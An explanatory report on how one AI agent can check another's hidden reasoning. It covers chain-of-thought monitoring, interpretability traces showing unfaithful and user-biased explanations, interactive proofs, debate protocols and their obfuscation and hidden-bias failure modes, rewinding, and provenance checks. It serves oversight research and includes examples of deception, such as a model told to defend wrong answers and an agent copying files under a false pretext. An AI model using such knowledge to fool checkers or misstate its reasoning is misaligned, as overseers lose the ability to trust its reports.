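# Can one AI agent check another's reasoning when that reasoning is hidden inside the model?

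## What one agent can see of another, and what it might check

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools. The model writes a command, ordinary software carries it out, the result goes back into the model's input, and the loop continues until the task ends. Agents browse the web, write and run code, and work alongside other agents. They also speed up AI research, according to the *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute. They do much of this work without anyone watching each step, so something has to check them, often another agent. One frontier agent now typically reviews another's actions and the reasoning text it writes while planning them, according to the institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

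That text is only part of what goes on. Much of what leads a model to its answer happens in numbers inside the network, which no other agent can read the way it reads a sentence. What a checking agent can establish in that position depends on how much of the other system it can see, and on what exactly it is trying to check. From here on, the model or agent under examination is the Subject model, and the one that examines it is the Checker. (Researchers who work on mathematical proof systems use the words prover and verifier for the same two roles.)

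### From a question to an answer

A language model takes in text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. A token is a word, a fragment of a word or a punctuation mark. Software picks one token using those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again, so a reply of 500 tokens takes 500 runs.

Within one run, the network turns each token into a list of numbers, thousands of entries long in a large model, and passes the list up through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an adjustment and adds it on:

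h(l+1) = h(l) + f_l(h(l))

Here h(l) is the list as it enters layer l, and f_l is that layer's computation, which also uses the lists for earlier tokens. These lists are the model's activations, and every new input produces new ones. The numbers that define f_l are the weights, which are set in training and stay the same between conversations. The weights and activations together are the model's internals.

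Most current models are transformers. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), a study from the AI company Anthropic, describes their two main components as layers that process information at each token's position and attention layers that move information between positions. An attention layer computes two lists of numbers for every token, a key and a value. To process the newest token, it compares that token with all the earlier keys and takes in a blend of the values, weighted towards those whose keys match best. Earlier keys and values do not change as the text grows, so the software stores them in a KV cache instead of computing them again. Some systems pass one agent's cache to another instead of a written message, so a third agent following the conversation has no message to read.

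A chain of thought (CoT) is the reasoning text that a model writes before its answer. Each token it writes becomes input to its next run, so the model can write down an intermediate result and use it later. Korbak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, see this as an opportunity for oversight, because a monitor can search the text for signs of an intention to misbehave. They add that monitoring misses some misbehaviour and that the opportunity may not last.

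Models can also take intermediate steps that they never write down, which is what latent reasoning means. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, the words "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it continued with "Austin". "Texas" appears nowhere in the text. Inside the network, though, the researchers found activity that stood for Texas, which activity for Dallas had set off and which in turn pushed the output towards Austin. (A direct shortcut from Dallas to Austin ran alongside it.)

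A model can perform only a limited number of sequential steps in one run because it has a fixed number of layers. If it needs more steps, it must write something and read it back. Models with recurrent depth can do more before writing each token because they pass information through some of their layers more than once. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* proposes a way to estimate how much step-by-step work an architecture allows between one piece of readable text and the next. Pachocki and colleagues (2026) report in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* that some architectural changes improve reasoning done without written text.

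### Why holding every number is not enough

Someone with a complete copy of a model's internals can recompute what the model does and still not know why it does it, because nobody wrote the weights by hand. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a long survey of research on the inner workings of models, points out that designers specify how a model learns but not what it learns. The survey uses the term "interpretability gap" for the difference between what models can do and what people understand about how they do it.

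Neurons are a network's smallest computing units. A typical neuron responds to many unrelated things, so the obvious approach of labeling each one with what it responds to mostly fails. Lindsey and colleagues give the usual partial explanation, superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons and so cannot reserve a neuron for each.

A toy case makes the difficulty concrete. Suppose a network has two neurons and three concepts to keep track of. It can give each concept its own direction, 120 degrees apart:

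A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87), C = (−0.5, −0.87)

Later layers can distinguish the three concepts as long as only one is present at a time. An observer who sees only the first neuron can't distinguish B from C, because both give a reading of −0.5. If B and C are present together, their lists add to (−1, 0), which matches none of the three directions. If all three are present, they cancel to zero, the same result as when none is present. The scheme is still useful because most concepts are absent most of the time. A real model does this with thousands of dimensions, and the observer starts without a list of the directions or the concepts.

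Lindsey and colleagues got around this by training a second, more readable network to imitate parts of the first. It has 30 million "features", units that often respond to one recognisable concept, and the researchers trace which features drive which others on a given prompt. On every prompt, the imitation misses some of the original activity, which the researchers include as an error term they cannot interpret. The method also takes the attention patterns as given, so it cannot show why the model attended to one word and not another. The researchers report satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and say that even those successes capture a small fraction of what the model was doing. They were specialists with full access to the internals of a small model that their own company had built.

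### Five levels of access

A Checker may have any of the following, and each level normally includes what comes before it.

1. Answer only: the Checker sees the final output and can perhaps put further questions.
2. Written reasoning: it also sees the chain of thought, or a summary of it that the provider supplies.
3. Activations: it also receives numbers that the network computed on this input (researchers train other models to put such numbers into words).
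4. Weights: it holds the network itself and can repeat the run.
5. Intervention: it can change the internals in the middle of a run and watch what happens to the output.

Researchers call the first two black-box access, because the Checker sees only text that went in or came out. The rest is white-box access.

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that monitoring a model's written reasoning can be far more effective at catching misbehaviour than monitoring its actions and outputs alone. A summary of that reasoning is less useful, because another model has typically written it and the Checker can't see what that model left out. The reasoning may therefore contain faults even if the Checker finds none in the summary.

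If the Subject model's operator sends the activations, the Checker has to trust that they are the real ones. A Checker that holds the weights can compute them itself. To repeat a run, it needs the random choices as well as the input, because the software usually picks tokens partly at random. Even then, the output may not match. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can slightly change the sum, and different chips add in different orders. When two tokens are nearly tied, that small difference can change which one is picked, and the two texts diverge from there. An honest operator can therefore fail a test that requires an exact match.

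Anyone who holds the weights on their own machine can also intervene, so the last two levels usually come together, but they give different kinds of evidence. Finding information in a model's activations does not show that the model used it, and Barez and colleagues warn researchers to think carefully about what they can conclude from the mere presence of information. An intervention tests whether the model uses the information. In the Dallas case, Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Texas features and switched on the ones for California, and the model answered "Sacramento". This is much better evidence of a hidden Texas step than reading the features could provide.

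An agent from another company exchanges text with the Subject model over a network connection, so it normally sees the answer and sometimes written reasoning or a summary of it. The company that built the Subject model has much more access, including to the model's internal activations. The AI Security Institute's *Loss of Oversight* (2026) lists probing activations among the techniques developers use, along with watching actions, reading chains of thought and running behavioural tests. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* (2026) describes a working example, in which small classifiers screen a model's internal activity before an AI reviewer reads its reasoning and tool use.

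Outsiders can get more access by contract. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements that give four independent assessors (Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire) the source code, training data, saved copies of models and conversations with staff that each assessment requires. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the arrangement but argues that it falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive had pledged. The access is for teams of people under negotiated terms, with rules about what they may publish. An agent that queries another company's agent in the ordinary course of business has no such access, and may not know even the general design of the other system. Redwood Research has proposed that companies work with third parties on verified reports of how much unwritten reasoning their architectures allow. It suggests that interviews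 with employees, plus a route for whistleblowing, might be enough to verify the reports.

Open-weight models are the exception, because anyone can download them. A Checker can run and alter its own copy, but this does not show whether the other agent is running the same weights.

### Four questions

"Is this agent's reasoning any good?" runs together four questions that need different evidence:

- Correctness: is the answer right?
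- Validity: does the stated argument support the answer?
- Faithfulness: does the stated argument describe the process that produced the answer?
- Provenance: did the output come from the claimed model, running on the claimed input?

Passing one of these checks does not guarantee passing another. Suppose a model writes that 16/64 equals 1/4 because the two sixes cancel. Its answer is correct, but its argument is invalid. The argument might still be faithful, if the network did in effect get the answer by striking out digits.

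Conversely, valid reasoning can lead to a wrong answer. Suppose a travel-booking agent writes that the train leaves at 9:10 and takes two hours, so it arrives at 11:10. The conclusion follows, but if the timetable is last year's, the answer may be wrong, and checking the logic won't reveal the error.

Provenance, meaning which model produced the answer, is also a separate question. A hosting company might charge for a large model and secretly run a small one. The customer would have a complaint even if the small model's answer was correct and its argument valid. Proof that the large model ran, though, is no evidence that its answer was right.

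The one real link among the four is that a valid argument from true premises guarantees a correct answer, no matter who produced it or how. This is why a mathematician can check a proof without knowing how its author found it. For the same reason, hidden reasoning may not matter much in tasks where the Checker can verify every premise and every step. Much useful checking is of this kind.

Faithfulness starts to matter when the Checker wants to infer something beyond the answer itself. The Checker may want to predict how the Subject model will behave on other inputs, since two methods that agree on one input can fail on different ones. It may also want to know the Subject's motive. If an agent copies a file to an outside server and writes that it was making a backup, the copying may be permissible and the explanation may make sense, but the Checker still wants to know whether that was the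 real reason.

Full faithfulness is a demanding standard, and oversight can often work without it. The AI Security Institute defines monitorability, a looser standard, as the degree to which one can tell from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. A monitor might catch a problem from a chain of thought that leaves out most of the computation, as long as it mentions that problem. The monitor might miss the problem if an otherwise accurate and nearly complete chain of thought omits it.

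### 36 + 59

All four questions can be applied to a small example from Lindsey and colleagues. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to add 36 and 59 and answer in one word, and it answered 95. When they asked how it had got the answer, it wrote that it had added the ones (6 + 9 = 15), carried the 1 and added the tens (3 + 5 + 1 = 9).

The answer is correct, and any Checker can confirm it by doing the sum. The explanation is also valid, because each step holds and the steps lead to 95. A Checker with black-box access would correctly pass both the answer and the explanation.

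The traced circuit was different, with two paths running in parallel. The first path estimated the sum. Features for numbers of roughly the right size fed into a feature for "something near 36 plus something near 60", which fed into one for a sum near 92. The second path found the last digit. Features for the last digits fed into what the researchers call a lookup table, a memorised entry for 6 + 9, which fed into a feature for sums that end in 5. The two paths then combined. This works because 95 is the closest number to 92 that ends in 5, and the next closest, 85, is seven away. An estimate that was off by four in either direction would still have led to 95.

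So the explanation is unfaithful, though not in every detail. The network does look up 6 + 9, but nothing in the traced paths corresponds to carrying, the central step in the method the model described. According to the researchers, the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations in its training data, and learned to do arithmetic by a different process, with nothing to make the two agree.

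The circuit comes from the imitation network, so it is a hypothesis about the original, and the part that the method leaves unexplained could include a carrying step. An intervention also supports the last-digit path. The same 6 + 9 feature was active when the model completed a journal citation with the year 1995, and when the researchers replaced it with the feature for 9 + 9, the prediction changed to 1998. That is what one would expect if the feature sets the last digit.

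The model explained the carrying after it had already written 95, so the explanation could not have helped produce the answer. Reasoning written before an answer is not always more dependable. In another of the study's prompts, the model had to find the cosine of 23,423 and multiply it by 5, and the user mentioned having worked the answer out by hand and got 4. The model wrote out its working and gave the cosine as 0.8. According to the trace, it got 0.8 by dividing the user's 4 by 5. When the researchers varied the suggested answer, the written working consistently ended at the new number. They describe the example as somewhat artificial, and they had a good guess beforehand about what they would find.

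These findings are from March 2025 and concern a lightweight model released in October 2024, and the researchers chose to present cases where their tools worked. The arithmetic example shows that a model can give a right answer and a sound explanation that does not describe the process it used. It does not show how often this happens, either in that model or in the much stronger ones of late 2026.

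The exchange doesn't show which model produced the answer. The researchers knew that the 95 came from Claude 3.5 Haiku because they ran the model themselves. An agent at another company would have received only a number and a sentence about carrying the 1, and almost any other model could have written both.

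## Theory: checking a stronger reasoner by questioning it

A Checker can confirm that 36 + 59 is 95 without knowing where the answer came from, and the same holds for some questions much too hard for it to answer alone. Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues formalized this idea in 1985 as the interactive proof. A weak but trusted party questions a powerful party it does not trust, choosing some of the questions at random, and then accepts or rejects a claim. The theory assumes nothing about how the powerful party works inside, so it suits a Checker that cannot read the Subject model's internals.

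### Completeness and soundness

A Checker can reject a true claim or accept a false one, and an interactive proof limits both errors. Hammond and Adam-Day (2024), in *Neural Interactive Proofs*, give the standard definition, with two error probabilities, ε_c and ε_s, that add up to less than 1:

- Completeness: if the claim is true, an honest Subject model gets the Checker to accept with probability at least 1 − ε_c.
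- Soundness: if the claim is false, the Checker rejects with probability at least 1 − ε_s, whatever the Subject model does.

Soundness demands much more than completeness, which concerns only one cooperative model that follows the rules. Soundness must hold for every possible model, including one that tries to cheat using unlimited computing power and a description of the protocol. A test score can't establish soundness, because a test covers only the models that somebody tried.

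The probabilities come from the Checker's own random choices, so the Checker can improve them by repeating the test with new random choices. If a false claim passes one round with probability at most 1/2, it passes k rounds with probability at most (1/2)^k.

### Checking a matrix product

Suppose the Subject model receives two 1000 by 1000 grids of numbers, A and B, and returns a grid C that it claims is their product. Each of the million entries in the product takes 1000 multiplications, so computing it by the schoolbook method takes a billion. Rusins Freivalds published a much cheaper check in 1977:

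1. The Checker flips 1000 coins and writes the results as a list t of zeros and ones.
2. It multiplies B by t, and then A by the result.
3. It multiplies C by t.
4. It accepts if the lists from steps 2 and 3 are the same.

Multiplying a grid by a list takes a million multiplications, so a round takes about three million. The Checker doesn't need to compute AB, because A(Bt) equals (AB)t.

If C is correct, the lists always match, so ε_c is zero. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) gives the argument for when C is wrong. Let D = AB − C. D has at least one nonzero entry, say in row j and column k. With every coin flip except the k-th fixed, entry j of Dt is some number s if the k-th flip gives 0, and s + D_jk if it gives 1. These numbers differ, so at most one is zero, and the lists disagree at least half the time. After 20 rounds, a wrong product passes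 with probability at most 1 in 1,048,576, and the Checker has done about 60 million multiplications instead of a billion.

A two-by-two example shows how the Checker can miss an error. Let A have rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B rows (1, 0) and (1, 1). The true product has rows (3, 2) and (7, 4), but the Subject model returns C with a 5 in place of the 4. If the coins give t = (1, 1), the Checker gets (5, 11) from A and B and (5, 12) from C, and rejects C. If they give (1, 0), it gets (3, 7) both times and misses the error.

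The Subject model must commit to C before the coins are flipped. Otherwise, it could pick a wrong C that happens to agree on that t. The arithmetic must also be exact, or harmless rounding differences would make honest answers fail.

Passing the check establishes that the product is correct, up to the stated error, but doesn't show how the model found it. The model may have used the schoolbook method or a faster one, copied the answer from another machine, or guessed. It gave no argument that the Checker could test for validity or faithfulness. The Checker has to run the check again to know whether the next product is correct.

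The coin flips mix the whole grid together, so the check catches a single wrong entry among a million half the time. A Checker that picked one entry at random and recomputed it would catch that error one time in a million. The difference between errors that spread and errors that stay in one place recurs in almost every protocol below.

### Training both sides

Freivalds could design his test by hand because matrix multiplication has a simple structure, but nobody can do the same for a question like "does this code do what the customer asked for in English?" In 2021, Anil and colleagues proposed having neural networks learn the protocol instead, in a setup they called a prover-verifier game. Training rewards the Checker for correct verdicts and gives the Subject model a partly conflicting goal. They hoped the two would settle into strategies that amount to a proof system.

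In the original game, the Subject model sends one message and the Checker decides. Hammond and Adam-Day prove that the two can reach equilibrium without having a valid proof system, by constructing a problem where this happens. Equilibrium here means that the Checker has committed to its best strategy and the Subject model gives its best response. They also show that a valid proof system may not be an equilibrium. Their version of the game allows many rounds of messages, which in theory lets the Checker verify a much larger class of problems.

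Training also tends to weaken soundness. The Checker learns from labelled examples, usually by reducing its average error, but soundness concerns the worst case. A Checker could be right 99% of the time and still pass one kind of bad code every time. A Subject model that gains from persuading the Checker has an incentive to produce that kind of code.

Amit and colleagues introduced Self-Proving Models in 2024, a method that trains the Subject model but not the Checker. As Zhang and colleagues describe it, a person specifies a fixed Checker, which questions the trained model about each answer. Soundness holds against every Subject model, and only the model's success at convincing the Checker is measured as an average. If training goes badly, the Checker rejects many good answers but doesn't start accepting bad ones. However, the method only works on problems that already have a known interactive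 proof, which rules out most of what agents do.

In 2024, Kirchner and colleagues used prover-verifier training for a different purpose, to make solutions easier to read. They trained models on the single-message game over several rounds of reinforcement learning. According to Hammond and Adam-Day, the helpful model became more accurate and the Checker became harder to fool. People working under time pressure also found the solutions easier to check. This helps with validity but isn't evidence of faithfulness, since a model can learn to write a clearer argument without changing how it gets its answers.

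### Debate

More fundamentally, the classical theory's best-known results apply only when the Checker can see how every step of the computation works. An agent's work often includes steps that nobody can fully write out, such as a person's judgement or a lookup in an outside database. Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026) note in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* that efficient checking is provably impossible for arbitrary computations with such steps, so any guarantee requires an added assumption.

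Debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, assumes that one of two powerful models will argue for the truth. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues illustrate it with code review in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2026). One model, the author, writes a large change to a program, and another, the reviewer, looks for faults. The reviewer claims that a function returns the wrong value for a particular input. The author traces the function step by step, and the reviewer disputes one step, a call to a library. The author cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer replies that the live system runs a different version. A person can then settle the dispute by looking up the version number, without reading the code.

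A more formal protocol, from Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras in 2024, adds cross-examination. It treats the task as a computation of T steps, each of which writes a 0 or a 1, sometimes by asking for a human judgement that may vary from one occasion to the next. Debater A claims that the computation ends in 1 with probability at least 2/3, and debater B denies it. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, set out the procedure:

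1. A states the probability that the next step writes a 1, given the earlier steps it depends on.
2. Each debater gets a random number from an independent copy of the other. The two numbers combine into one that neither debater controls, and this decides whether the step counts as a 1 or a 0, using A's stated probability.
3. B either lets the step stand or stops the debate and disputes A's probability.
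4. If B stops the debate, the Checker runs that single step many times and compares the average with what A stated. A loses if the gap is too large, and otherwise B loses.
5. If B never stops the debate, the Checker takes the last step as the result.

The Checker examines at most one step, however long the computation is, but checking that step can take many samples. The number depends on a constant K, which measures how much the final result can change when the probabilities of single steps change. With K = 1, the protocol's formula gives roughly 20 million samples. The formula comes from a proof, and nobody tried to minimize the number of samples, but no human judge could supply 20 million judgements.

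The assumption of a truthful debater is a large one. It amounts to having one of the powerful models on the Checker's side, as Guan and colleagues put it, and oversight matters most when nobody knows whether any model can be trusted. The truthful debater may also miss the error if both debaters share the same blind spots. Experiments have been mildly encouraging. Judges did better when two models debated than when a single model argued for an answer that was equally likely to be right or wrong. But Kenton and colleagues found in 2024 that debate added relatively little to what the judge could do alone. They suggested this may be partly because they had not trained their models to debate.

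### Flaws that nobody can find

Barnes and Christiano described a deeper problem in 2020, which they called obfuscated arguments. In the original form of debate, a debater supports a claim by splitting it into subclaims, and the opponent picks one to attack. A dishonest debater can split an easy question into subclaims that are all very hard. Suppose exactly one of 100 subclaims is false. The honest opponent can tell that the conclusion is wrong but can't locate the false subclaim. If it picks at random, it attacks a true subclaim 99 times out of 100 and loses. The dishonest debater doesn't need to be able to locate the flaw either. Brown-Cohen and colleagues report that such arguments arose naturally in earlier debate experiments.

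The cross-examination protocol avoids this problem because A must go through all T steps, each small enough to judge. In the code example, the author would have to document how and why every piece of the program works. That requirement removes much of what made debate attractive.

Prover-estimator debate, which first appeared in 2025, is meant to avoid the trap. Alice still splits her claim into subclaims, but Bob only has to give each one a probability of being true. Alice then chooses one of Bob's probabilities and says whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim until it reaches a subclaim a person can judge.

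Alice now has to find the flaw. If her 100 subclaims contain an error that neither debater can locate, Bob can assign low probabilities, and Alice can't reliably show that any one of them is unreasonable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can always find probabilities that Alice can't distinguish from the truth, using not much more computation than she does.

Bob can also use his new power against honest arguments. Suppose a true conclusion needs all 100 subclaims to hold, and Bob gives each a probability of 99%. If the subclaims are independent, the conclusion has a probability of only 37%, and Alice would have to show that 99% was too low for a particular subclaim. The protocol therefore assumes stability, meaning that small changes in the subclaims' probabilities don't change the conclusion's probability much. A chain of steps that must all hold generally doesn't meet this assumption,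 but a program with many overlapping tests can, because no single test matters much.

Only completeness depends on the assumption. Without it, an honest Bob still wins on average against a false argument, but Alice may lose with a true one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this as the safe way to fail, and argue that people should distrust any conclusion that depends very precisely on many imprecise judgements. That is reasonable for code review but harder to accept for mathematics, where most long proofs are sequences of steps that depend on earlier ones, although software can often check each step exactly.

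The July 2026 revision corrects an error in the main theorem. The earlier version defined stability using the probability of each subclaim conditional on others, while the revision uses the probability of each subclaim on its own. The theorem describes models that have trained against each other until neither can do much better, and it doesn't give an agent a way to test an answer from an unfamiliar agent.

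### A correct verdict with another purpose

All these protocols aim at a correct verdict. Holland, Zhu and Xue point out that many arguments can lead to the same verdict, so a debater can choose among them for reasons of its own. In their example, a debater that has to show a bridge is unsafe does so truthfully, but selects evidence that also suggests the owner neglected maintenance, which nobody asked about.

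They make this precise in the cross-examination protocol. At each step, debater A adds a small bias to its honest estimate or subtracts it, depending on a hidden yes-or-no fact. If the bias is below a certain limit (1/2400 when K = 1), A's chance of winning stays within 1.4 percentage points of what it would be without the bias. The amount that the record of the debate reveals about the hidden fact grows at least in proportion to the number of steps and to the square of the bias, until the fact is fully revealed.

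The proof covers how much information the record contains, and does not show that a human reader would notice that information or change their mind. It also assumes that the steps are uncertain enough to leave room for bias.

As part of the remedy, Holland and colleagues let B complain about a persistent bias over a window of recent steps, even when no single step is far enough off to dispute. By their formula, a window of 256 steps is enough to catch the largest bias that the single-step check lets through. The biased debater then wins at most one in 150 debates, while an unbiased one with a true claim still wins at least 60% of the time. The Checker has to do more work, and the fix covers only this kind of bias.

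### Rewinding the Subject model

Guan and colleagues do without the truthful debater by having the Checker reset the Subject model between questions, which it could not do to a person. If the Checker controls the machine on which the model runs, it can save the model's state, ask a question, restore the saved state and ask another. The model answers the second question with no memory of the first.

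This prevents a cheating model from adapting each answer to earlier questions. Its answers to all possible questions at a saved point are already fixed, as if written in a long document, and the Checker can look up a few lines without receiving the rest.

The document contains a record of the computation, encoded so that the Checker can test it by reading small parts. It also contains the claimed result of every query to a "black box", such as a human judge. Repeating all these queries would be impractical, so the protocol assumes that the computation is robust: its output stays the same if up to a fraction ε of the black-box answers change. To get a wrong output past the Checker, the model must then falsify more than a fraction ε of the answers, and random sampling will probably find a false one. With ε = 0.3, the chance that 80 samples all miss is at most 0.7^80, less than one in two trillion.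 Like the coin flips in the matrix check, robustness prevents a lie from being confined to one place.

The researchers tried the protocol on a small image classifier that guesses a handwritten digit from six pixels and is right 59.4% of the time. The computation applied the classifier to many random six-pixel views of one image and reported whether most of them voted for a given digit. With 67 million views, the Checker consulted the classifier 80 times and needed about an eighth of the time that direct evaluation took. The Subject model needed about 60 times as long as direct evaluation. With only 256 views, the Checker itself took about 7,000 times as long as simply doing the computation, and it began to save time at around seven million views. (The classifier's answers came from a stored table. If each query meant running a large model, the savings would start much sooner.)

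These tests show that the protocol runs, but they give little evidence about whether it is useful. The researchers selected 50 images on which the vote was robust, and they acknowledge that for a simple majority the Checker could have sampled about as many views itself, without a Subject model. The protocol would be more useful for computations that choose later queries based on earlier answers, but the researchers did not test any.

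Rewinding also fails if the Subject model has any storage that the Checker does not rewind. An agent with tools could save a note to a file and read it after the reset. A Checker that talks to another company's agent can resend the opening of an earlier conversation, but it cannot know whether the company's servers kept a record of what followed. The method therefore suits a company that runs its own model in a sealed environment. The Checker needs control over the machine, but it does not have to understand the model's weights or reason about them, as it would for other kinds of guarantee.

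### What each check has to satisfy

Zhang and colleagues ask when a person can accept a claim from a language model by questioning it, without seeing its internals or reconstructing how it got the answer. They call this verifiability without transparency. Their Checker is human and makes mistakes, which the classical theory does not allow for, and the same conditions make sense for a fallible AI Checker:

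- The claim is definitely true or false, and stays fixed. If the model revises its answer, the review starts again.
- A false claim passes each check with probability at most q, however the model answers.
- The Checker carries out each check correctly with probability at least c, even if the model words its answers to make that difficult.
- When the claim is true, an honest model supplies what the check needs with probability at least a.
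- Enough checks fit within the Checker's time and attention.

The chance that a false claim passes one check is then at most

q̄ = 1 − c(1 − q)

The Checker starts with a score of 1, multiplies it by 1/q̄ after each pass, and rejects at the first failure. If it accepts only when the score reaches 1/δ, it accepts a false claim with probability at most δ. A true claim passes n checks with probability at least (ac)^n, so each extra check also adds a chance of rejecting a true claim.

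The range between these two limits can be narrow. In one example, a person uses Freivalds' check on 20 by 20 matrices and wants to accept at most 5% of false claims and at least 90% of true ones. If a and c are both around 0.99, five checks meet both targets, accepting at most 3.3% of false claims and at least 91.1% of true ones. With four checks the person accepts too many false claims, and with six they reject too many true ones. The values of a and c are assumptions, and nobody has measured them in people.

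The number of checks needed depends heavily on q. Suppose a model proposes a conference schedule that has to meet 100 requirements, such as no speaker being in two rooms at once. A bad schedule may break only one of them, so a random spot check has a 1 in 100 chance of landing on the fault. If the organiser carries out each check correctly 90% of the time, the schedule has to pass 332 checks to bring the risk of a missed fault down to 5%. Checking all 100 requirements once, without mistakes, would settle whether the schedule is valid. Random questioning is more useful when one error would show up in many of the possible checks, which isn't the case for a list of separate requirements.

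Both q and c must hold against every strategy the model could use. A Checker's average accuracy on a benchmark is not evidence that they do, and Zhang and colleagues offer no way to get such limits for an ordinary conversation. A language model can play the Checker, but the guarantee holds only if somebody can prove how often it passes false claims.

### Ordinary language models as Checkers

*Trust but Verify* (Sedoc, Zhang and Foster, 2026) tests the question-and-answer format on commercial models with no special training for it. The Subject model answers a multiple-choice question and supports its answer with three to five subclaims and a short explanation. The Checker sees all of this but not the Subject's private reasoning. On each turn, it accepts the answer, rejects it, or challenges the weakest subclaim, for up to 12 turns. The researchers then test whether answers that the Checker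 accepted and the Subject never changed are more accurate than the rest, as they should be if questioning works.

They used GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, and 513 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a harder test that covers many fields.

| Subject model and Checker | Test | Share accepted unchanged | Accuracy of those | Accuracy of the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPQA Diamond | 77% | 84.2% | 52.2% |
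| GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini | GPQA Diamond | 43% | 97.6% | 62.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | GPQA Diamond | 57% | 97.3% | 90.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 | Humanity's Last Exam | 31% | 15.2% | 22.3% |
| GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Humanity's Last Exam | 52% | 59.0% | 31.0% |

Zhang and colleagues, using the same project's records, give different figures for the first pairing: Haiku accepted 55% of answers, and 93.5% of those were correct. Either way, Haiku's acceptance was informative on GPQA Diamond. On Humanity's Last Exam, it was uninformative or slightly misleading (the margin of error just includes no difference).

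Sedoc and colleagues conclude that the format works where the Checker knows the field. They say that on the harder test, Haiku challenged what it dimly recognised and accepted what it couldn't evaluate at all. This is plausible, but they inferred the Checker's knowledge from the results rather than measuring it separately. Some of the results fit this explanation less well. GPT-5.4-mini did best in chemistry, where every answer it accepted was right, though it accepted only 16%, about 15 questions. They attribute this to errors in multi-step derivations that a Checker can catch without knowing much chemistry. With the much stronger pairing of GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, accepted answers in engineering were less accurate than the rest, though on only 25 questions.

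A simpler method, asking Sonnet each GPQA question eight times and keeping only unanimous answers, did about as well. It kept 72% of the questions, and 91.5% of those answers were correct. Questioning by Haiku took about three model calls per question instead of eight. It also caught mistakes that the simpler method missed, rejecting 8 of the 12 wrong answers on which Sonnet had been unanimous. When both methods accepted an answer, it was correct 96.3% of the time.

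All of this assumes that the Subject model defends the answer it thinks is best. Zhang and colleagues dropped that assumption by giving Sonnet the correct answer to each GPQA question and telling it to argue for a wrong one. Haiku accepted the wrong answer in 12 of 198 cases. When Sonnet was also told that it faced a smaller model and should keep up a convincing defence, Haiku accepted 18, an increase that could be due to chance. In the ordinary runs, Haiku had accepted 7 of Sonnet's 47 honest mistakes, a higher rate. That may be because honest mistakes cluster on hard questions, while the deliberate ones included easy questions where Haiku could see the error. The experiment tried only two sets of instructions on one model, so it doesn't show what a model trained to make Haiku accept wrong answers could do, and soundness would have to cover that model too.

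## Theory: what full access to the network can prove

None of the protocols so far required the Checker to look inside the Subject model. A Checker that has the weights can also run the network itself. Provenance is the easiest thing to check this way, because the claim that this model produced this text from this input concerns one specific calculation.

Provenance can fail without anyone cheating. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes tests of companies that host the open-weight model Kimi K2. Some hosts' versions were only 61–72% similar to a reference copy, based on rough statistics about how the model called its tools. The paper also describes a bug at Anthropic that went unnoticed for weeks. It prevented the model from choosing the most likely tokens, so the model sometimes answered English questions with Thai or Chinese characters.

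### Re-running part of the work

Chong, Ohsaki and Ng (2025), in *Tractable Asymmetric Verification for Large Language Models via Deterministic Replicability*, propose that agents check one another by repeating random samples of the work:

1. The Subject model writes its answer, and software divides it into k equal segments.
2. A Checker picks a segment at random. It gives its own copy of the model the original prompt and all of the answer up to that segment.
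3. The copy writes the segment again, with the same settings and the same random seed.
4. The Checker compares the two versions, and any difference counts as a sign of tampering.

The Checker can start in the middle because each token depends only on the text before it. If f of the k segments are false and q Checkers each re-run r of them, the chance that at least one Checker finds a false segment is

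P = 1 − [C(k − f, r) / C(k, r)]^q

where C(n, r) is the number of ways to choose r things from n. With one segment each, the bracket is simply the share of honest segments. If someone has altered 5% of the segments and 60 are re-run at random, the chance of catching one is 1 − 0.95^60, or about 95%.

That figure depends on the share of altered segments, not on the length of the job. In a job of 10,000 segments, 60 checks repeat 0.6% of the work. Those checks will almost certainly expose a company that swapped in a cheaper model throughout. But if an agent changed only one segment, perhaps the one with the bank account number, the checks have a 0.6% chance of finding it.

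For short answers, checking random samples can take more computation than re-running the whole answer. Chong and colleagues report that Llama 3 took 32.13 seconds to write 792 tokens and 2.59 seconds to rewrite the last 50, about a twelfth of the time. But those 50 tokens are only a sixteenth of the answer, so rewriting them took slightly longer per token than writing the original. Suppose an answer has 20 segments and one is false. A single Checker that re-ran all 20 would be certain to find the false one. Sixty Checkers that each re-ran one segment chosen at random would do three times as much work and still miss it about 5% of the time.

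The method also needs identical hardware. When Chong and colleagues generated text on one type of graphics chip and checked it on another, honest work failed the check because of the rounding differences described earlier. Outputs can vary even when the software is the same. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which 1,000 runs of one prompt produced 80 different outputs, even though the model always chose the top-scoring token.

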